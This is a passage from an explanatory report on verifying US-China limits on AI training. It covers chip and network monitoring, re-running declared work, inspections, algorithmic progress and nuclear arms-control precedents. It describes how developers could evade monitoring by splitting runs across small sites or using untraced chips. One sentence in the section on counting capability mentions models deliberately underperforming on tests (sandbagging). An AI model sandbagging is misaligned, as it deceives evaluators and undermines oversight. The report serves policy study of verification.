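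Some leading AI chips already have part of what this requires. Their "confidential computing" features protect data from outsiders during a calculation and can prove which software is running. Harack and colleagues think such chips could soon cover an important share of AI computing, but they want more research on whether the features would withstand an attack by a skilled government.

They are more doubtful about adding new monitoring features to chips. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to cooperate, and it would take years for the new chips to replace a meaningful share of the old ones. A state would also have to trust that a rival's chip contained nothing besides the monitoring features. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so inspectors could examine a sample but not the chips in use.

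### Added hardware on data-centre networks

Separate devices on the network could avoid some of these problems. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange results over cables and switches. A device on these connections could compute a commitment to all the traffic, and the developer could later show that its declared training run accounted for that traffic.

Such a device can be much simpler than an AI chip, so the two states could build it together in an older factory or test it thoroughly. Neither would then have to trust the other's most advanced technology. Harack and colleagues estimate that governments might design, build and install the first devices in as little as several months. But they say many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of doing so on a large scale, so their estimate should not be treated as a timetable.

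The devices record only what passes through them, so inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre had no other connections between its chips and keep checking that none were added. Harack and colleagues suggest using signed chip records and network devices together, because a cheater would then have to defeat two systems that work in different ways.

### Re-running samples of declared work

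Commitments prove that a developer has not changed its files, but not that the files describe a lawful training run, so somebody has to check the contents. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which both states would build, maintain and guard together. The developer would send its code, data and weights there in encrypted form. Computers at the centre would check the files against the earlier commitments and run tests that both states had reviewed, and only the result would leave the building.

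One useful test is to repeat part of the training. A developer saves the weights at regular intervals, so the neutral data centre can start from one saved version, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result matches the next saved version. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently, so the two states would have to agree on how close the match must be.

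A small sample is enough to catch substantial cheating. Suppose the developer divides a run into 10,000 pieces and the neutral data centre repeats 100 of them, chosen at random. If 3 per cent of the pieces are false, the chance of finding at least one of them is 95 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Repeating 1 per cent of a run that took 100,000 chips for 90 days would take 1,000 such chips for 90 days, so the facility could be fairly small.

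In principle, a developer could instead produce a mathematical proof that it had done the training correctly, without revealing anything else. At present, this would take far too much computing to be practical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that such proofs would multiply the computing work by 500,000, so the 90-day run would take more than 120,000 years on the same chips.

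Nobody has built a neutral data centre, and a government might refuse to send its most valuable models to one, however good the encryption. The method also works only for declared runs, so it can show that a declaration is false but cannot find a data centre that the other state has left out.

### Inspectors and interviews

Inspectors could count chips, compare serial numbers with the inventory, look for extra cables and check that seals were intact. If the agreement allowed challenge inspections, they could also visit an undeclared site that looked suspicious in satellite images. Training a large model involves many people, so interviews and protected whistleblowers might reveal a run that left no clear physical trace. Small projects employ fewer people, so they are less likely to leak.

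States could organise these measures faster than they could develop new hardware, but Harack and colleagues do not think an agreement should depend on them alone. Employees may lie or not know the truth, and an inspector inside a data centre might steal secrets. The same building may serve a company, an intelligence agency and an army, so the host may have military and intelligence secrets to protect as well as its AI models. The report therefore advises governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which would make later inspections easier to accept.

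Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about the work done inside data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their forecast depends on technology that nobody has yet tried on a large scale, and it assumes that governments want the system enough to pay for it and allow it into their data centres.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has already let outsiders examine its work closely. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, announced that the company was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

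The first results show the value and limits of such access. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers still have to trust its judgement on points they cannot check.

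Anthropic considers some information about compute and training too commercially sensitive to publish, and a state would have to declare this same information under the reference rule. The precedent is also modest because Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, METR is not a rival government, and it was not checking whether the company had kept to a limit on compute. The arrangement does show that a leading developer can let outsiders work among its staff and still prevent its secrets from being published.

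### Training spread over many sites

Developers can spread their chips across many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train a model across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, 100 sites with 1,000 chips each could do the same work as one site with 100,000. Each site would use about 1 MW and need no more cooling than an ordinary commercial building, so satellites would probably not detect them.

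A rule that covered only large data centres would be easy to get around, because a developer could split a training run across many small ones. The reference rule applies to the whole run, wherever the chips are, but monitors would then need information about small sites too. This makes the chip inventory more important than the photographs. The developer would still have to acquire 100,000 chips, and tracking them from the factory works equally well whether they end up in one building or a hundred.

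### Better algorithms

A fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive as developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They combined the published training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute required for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

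If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train with 2019 methods would need about 2 × 10²⁴ with 2025 methods. A secret site with 10,000 H100s could then train it in about a week instead of 289 days. To keep covering the same capabilities at this rate of progress, governments would have to lower the limit tenfold about every three and a half years, and they would soon have to look for sites too small for satellites to recognise.

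Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the factor of 44 may not apply to runs a million times larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs but much more in large ones. Small experiments would then underestimate progress in the largest models. This would somewhat reassure monitors, since a cheater limited to small runs would benefit less from the improvements than developers of large declared models.

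There are signs that AI progress sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

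How well a compute limit would work depends heavily on the reason for the change. A limit would have restrained OpenAI if it mainly used more compute, but would lose its effect sooner than the earlier trend suggested if OpenAI mainly found better algorithms. The graph plots loss against release dates, not compute, so it doesn't show which happened. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a user called gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a larger supply of chips all at once. If so, the sudden drop was partly OpenAI catching up, though the comment relies on public remarks and guesses about which model was which.

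### Gains made after pretraining

Developers also improve a model after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining loss was about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

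A compute limit can cover this stage if it counts all the compute used to train a model. Otherwise a developer could report each stage as a separate run below the limit. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared instead sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for training after the first stage, a tenth of its general limit. Neither approach would count the compute that a finished model uses to answer a question, and models such as o3 give better answers when they run for longer.

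Some researchers would rather limit loss than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's loss figures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of the reply, companies that had reached a limit on loss would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and could use the time to find better training methods.

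Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would account for better algorithms, but it would be much harder for a foreign government to check. Loss has no outward sign comparable to the buildings and electricity that chips need. A monitor could measure it only by running the model on text that the developer had not used in training. OpenAI used its own private code for this when it measured its loss. Two states would need a test text that both trusted and neither had seen, as well as access to each other's most advanced models.

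## What each case implies for restrictions on AI

### An AI version of underground testing

In 1963 governments banned the nuclear tests they could monitor from outside the testing country and left underground tests legal. If AI negotiations followed the same pattern, governments would limit only what a rival's satellites can photograph, such as very large data centres.

That would leave out a great deal. A developer could split a training run across many small sites, or look for better algorithms in experiments that need only a few chips. It could also run a finished model for longer on each question, which, as Daley points out, can produce new abilities without more training. After 1963 the nuclear powers carried out about one underground test a week, and AI developers would have a similar reason to shift their efforts to whatever an agreement left out. Those efforts would be harder to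 monitor than underground explosions, which send out seismic waves, because a small computing experiment sends out nothing that another country could record.

An agreement that relied only on outside observation might not cover training. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably find out in detail what computations another state is running. The agreement could then limit the size or power supply of data centres, but not how their owners used them.

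The 1963 treaty was narrow partly because instruments were weak, but also because the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing underground however good the seismometers were. If military and commercial interests similarly limit what an AI agreement covers, better monitoring would not necessarily widen it. A partial limit may still be worth having. The test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and a limit on the largest training runs would be useful if those runs produce the most dangerous models. How long that remains true depends on how much small experiments contribute to progress, which researchers dispute.

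### Data centres as silos

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers while both sides were learning to put more warheads on each missile. A limit on data centres would likewise leave developers free to get more out of their existing chips. This hidden improvement could be larger than the one in missiles. SALT II allowed at most ten warheads on the largest Soviet missile, whereas Patel and Han's small-scale experiments suggest that better data and training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given test score about 44-fold in six years.

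SALT II partly solved the problem by counting launchers by type, whatever each one held. An AI agreement could similarly count every chip in a large data centre as if it were training a model, so nobody would need to look inside. But this rule would be a much greater burden than the one for missiles, because a country that used most of those chips to answer users' questions would still use up its allowance. Governments would therefore either want a very high limit, which would leave room for several huge training runs, or have to accept monitoring inside the data centres.

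Inspectors could eventually count warheads, but AI researchers have no comparable way to measure capability. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty told the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. Researchers are developing methods to read an AI model's inner workings, but these do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Testing a model's behaviour is not a full substitute, since the model may perform below its real ability (sandbagging). An agreement that began with data centres might therefore have no reliable way to move on to capability, even though the superpowers were able to move from launchers to warheads.

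### Looking for a trace in the open

The CFC-11 case suggests that monitors should look for evidence that does not depend on what governments report. Computing leaves traces, mainly heat and electricity use, but they are much less useful as evidence than a gas. CFC-11 is recognisable anywhere in the world and lasts for decades, whereas the heat from a training run is the same as the heat from any other computing and soon disappears into the air.

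A closer equivalent would be to compare the number of chips that factories had made with the number that owners declared, as atmospheric scientists compared the CFC-11 in the air with the production that governments reported. Monitors could treat a large shortfall as a sign of hidden data centres. Chips sold before the agreement would cause the same difficulty as old foam, because nobody knows exactly how many there are. The million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced would be more than enough for a large secret run.

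A finished model can also provide evidence that its developer broke the restrictions. If a company sells access to the model, outsiders can test it, and an unexplained jump in ability would be grounds for suspicion. But this evidence appears only after training, and outsiders could not test a model that a government kept for its own use.

The CFC-11 finding was persuasive partly because reported production had fallen to almost nothing, so substantial new emissions were suspicious. Even a good chip count would be weaker evidence of a breach, because computing is legal and growing quickly, and most of what monitors observed would be innocent. A five-year delay in finding a breach was tolerable for the ozone layer but would probably be far too long for AI.

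### What is different about AI

Late discovery would matter more for AI, partly because models can be copied. Inspectors who watch workers cut up a missile know that it is gone, but nobody could be sure that a developer had deleted every copy of a model. Even a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes and fits on a single disk. Daley therefore argues that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

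Monitors would have to work quickly. If they noticed a 90-day training run after a month and needed another month to get inspectors inside, only a third of the run would remain. Daley suggests that chips report during training, and that states agree in advance on a fast way to challenge suspicious activity and on penalties such as extra inspections or loss of access to each other's markets.

The chips also have many lawful uses. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrast them with the nerve agent sarin, which they say has no civilian use. The same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous instead of whether a substance was present. A limit on compute avoids that judgement because inspectors need only check how much training took place. They could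 still see the other work in the building, however.

Private companies own much of this equipment and hold many of the secrets, so a government would have to force them to cooperate. The companies might worry about commercial rivals as well as foreign spies. Pay is another problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

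Other differences make checking easier. The Soviet Union built its missiles in closed factories, and the United States had no inspectors stationed outside any of them until the INF Treaty. Most advanced AI chips come from a few companies, mainly outside the United States and China, so monitors could count many of the chips where they are made. Computing also allows one state to confirm the result of an agreed check without seeing the other's private data, as an article in Lawfare explains. Missile inspection has no close equivalent to this.

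### Daley's feedback loop

Daley thinks that the familiar problems of verification would make one another worse in the case of AI. The argument concerns an agreement between the United States and China much like the reference rule, which would allow large training runs only if the developer declared them and accepted monitoring. Its purpose would be to give each side warning of what the other was doing, and the loop has four steps:

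1. A state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. The other state, with less data, is less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

AI could speed up the loop, because software that helps find a hidden training run can also extract other secrets from the same data. Regular totals of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in those totals might reveal how reliable a country's computers are. The other side could also store the data, so a government would have to consider what more advanced AI might extract from it years later.

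The test ban talks support the first two steps. Khrushchev restricted inspections partly to protect Soviet secrets. When the planned network of stations in the Soviet Union shrank, the United States asked to search a larger area around each tremor, which is also a small example of the fourth step.

The third step is less reliable. Between 1960 and 1963 the United States lowered its demand from 20 inspections a year to seven, even though by then it also wanted to ban smaller tests. In the 1980s it dropped its demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections when Moscow became willing to accept them. Doubt raises the standard only if people who want to block an agreement have the power to do so, and they may object for other reasons anyway, as the Joint Chiefs did.

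New methods can also break the fourth step. Comparing surface waves with body waves made most inspections unnecessary without giving anyone more access to Soviet territory. Private computation of the kind the Lawfare article describes might do the same for AI. Daley wants every monitoring method to be "filterable", meaning it should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the other side collected and kept. So far, researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in only six narrow tasks. No treaty safeguard can limit what an intelligence agency works out by combining the monitoring results with satellite images and news of who a laboratory is hiring.

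In Coe and Vaynman's model, agreement depends on how much access a monitor needs and how much the other side can safely allow. AI that extracts more from the same data reduces both amounts, so it could help or hurt the chance of agreement. It hurts if the safe amount shrinks faster than the necessary amount. Daley gives good reasons to think this could happen, but nobody has measured either amount.

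Daley's remedies would slow the loop but not stop it. Governments would agree beforehand on which methods of cheating the system must detect, and independent teams would try those methods and report how often the cheating went undetected. Opponents would then find it harder to raise a new hypothetical way of cheating whenever a deal came close.

### Baker's study of nuclear verification

Baker (2023) was more hopeful in an earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which examined treaties that stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, treaties that limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest verification system for each kind of treaty had no known major failure and had detected every known attempt at a serious violation.

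There were at most a few such attempts, so this record is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that misses one violation in four would still catch three in a row 42 per cent of the time (0.75³), and nobody can count undetected violations. If the American accusation of February 2026 is true, the test ban's monitoring stations recorded a Chinese nuclear explosion in 2020 that analysts could not identify as one.

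The first kind of treaty may be the best comparison for AI. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track uranium and plutonium, which, like AI chips, have civilian uses and are the hardest inputs to obtain. Unlike chips, they also emit radiation, which makes them easier to track. At first, inspectors concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, so governments greatly strengthened the system. A limit on AI training would face the same danger, because the most serious breach would probably happen in an undeclared data centre.

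Baker compares the obstacles to AI verification with those that nuclear inspectors overcame. A government may not want to reveal where its data centres are, for example, but nearly all states have declared their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even told each other where their missile bases were. Baker concludes that the foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than in the nuclear case if engineers first developed affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and if governments set up a limited monitoring system early, so that they could expand it quickly once they wanted to. The strongest nuclear verification systems grew in this way, with the superpowers accepting inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

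Baker and Daley disagree mainly about how the problems combine. Baker considers each obstacle separately and finds a nuclear precedent for it. But a government that would accept any one of these burdens might still refuse all of them together, and Daley's loop explains how one burden could increase another. Baker's study suggests that verification could be manageable for governments that want an agreement. It leaves aside other reasons talks might fail, so it doesn't show that governments will want one.

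### The Uppsala studies

In April 2026 Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held an event to study a database of arms control agreements and apply the lessons to AI. Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Monitoring instruments did not get worse in those years, so the cause was probably political, although governments may also have had fewer easy agreements left to make.

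The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other in 1972, which is why they needed satellites to check compliance with SALT I. The researchers infer that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, but this history fits the need for vulnerability better than the need for trust.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms from the same database. In two-party treaties, 95 per cent of the mechanisms relied on the parties inspecting each other. All the promises not to interfere with national technical means, and all the bans on concealment, came from two-party treaties. The United States and China could copy these clauses, for example by promising not to hide cooling equipment from satellites.

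Two teams drew different conclusions from this evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international body that would monitor electricity and chip exports continuously and send inspectors automatically when something looked wrong. They note that states rarely demand an inspection when the suspected state has a powerful protector. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, recommend starting with government oversight of AI laboratories and preparing an international inspectorate for later. They also found that international bodies ran nine of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. The database records what treaties provided for, so it cannot show which arrangement worked better.

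Wan and colleagues scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements, and they expect AI oversight to remain fairly light. They think reporting rules and checks triggered by particular events would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data, which would be harder to carry out and to justify.

### Research first or political will first

People who want limits on AI disagree about what has to come first. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement saying that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI progress (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools. The text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, adds that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On this view, policy cannot replace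 research, because a law cannot require a company to prove what its chips are doing until someone has invented a way to prove it.

The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, makes the stronger claim that nuclear limits were impossible until engineers had built tools to count warheads and to tell a weapons programme from a power plant. This is wrong about warheads, because SALT I limited launchers when neither side could count the warheads on the other's missiles, and the inspectors who counted them under START I needed little equipment. The claim is closer to the truth for silos, since the United States would almost certainly not have agreed to limit them without satellites.

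Some of the research has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, describes a pilot system that records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs the work to check it. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo, which builds such hardware and would benefit from more funding, cites as models Project Vela and the measurements that the superpowers made at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988. Both produced useful science, but neither shows that research leads to agreement. Vela had largely solved the problem of identifying explosions by about 1970, 26 years before the full test ban, and the 1988 measurements followed a change of policy in Moscow.

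The opposing view is that governments develop the instruments to verify an agreement once they want one. Vela grew out of the test ban talks, and the Nixon administration reinstated the Hexagon satellite because its SALT proposals depended on the satellite. Governments can also agree on an aim and fill in the rules later. The Montreal Protocol first required a partial cut in CFCs and later a full phase-out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have already designed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and use chip tracking to verify compliance.

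Waiting for research could also make AI harder to restrict. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) warns that restraint becomes much harder once developers have released a capability or nuclear planners have adopted it. Delay could make monitoring harder too. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules about data centres after about five years of serious effort. If the trend Patel and Han measured continued, the compute needed for a given result would fall about 23-fold in that time. A model that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 4,300, few enough to fit in a building that satellites would probably not detect.

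Opponents of any limit can also exploit a demand for perfect checks. Daley expects some objections to a compute limit to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". In Kieninger's account of the MIRV talks, Nixon and Kissinger demanded inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse. But a technical objection that helps opponents of a limit can still be correct. The Hardtack II tests helped critics of a test ban but also revealed a real fault in the Geneva network.

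The history favors the view that political will comes first, but political will did not always produce the instruments in time. The United States could offer to limit silos in 1972 because it had been photographing them for more than a decade, originally for intelligence. Governments that waited to begin research until they wanted an AI agreement might lose years they could not spare. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by researchers from China and Western countries, therefore discusses how to develop verification methods that both sides would trust. The Group of Scientific Experts developed such methods for the test ban before diplomats were ready to negotiate, though its work took two decades.

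Research and general goodwill would not settle a conflict of interests. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal. The Soviet Union rejected the missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted one in 1972, when it had caught up. Daley sees the same problem for the leader, because a country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the race has little reason to let its rival monitor it.

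### What governments have agreed

No government has accepted an international limit on AI training. The United States and China have made narrower commitments, beginning with an agreement in November 2024 on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on that agreement with official talks about other military uses.

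In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them to exchanging views on risks and benefits but set no limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned that such talks would be vulnerable to disputes over access and verification. A week after the agreement, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

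Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

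The promise would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and say it would still be limited after five years of serious effort. The two governments have reached an understanding about something neither can observe, but not about training runs, which need chips and buildings that monitors can count. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the promise may have been easy to make because it required little of either side, since both armed forces probably want to keep people in charge of major operations anyway.

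The United States is meanwhile restricting Chinese AI unilaterally. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened controls on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, more of the world's AI chips will come from factories that foreign monitors can enter only with China's permission, which will make it harder to count chips at the source.
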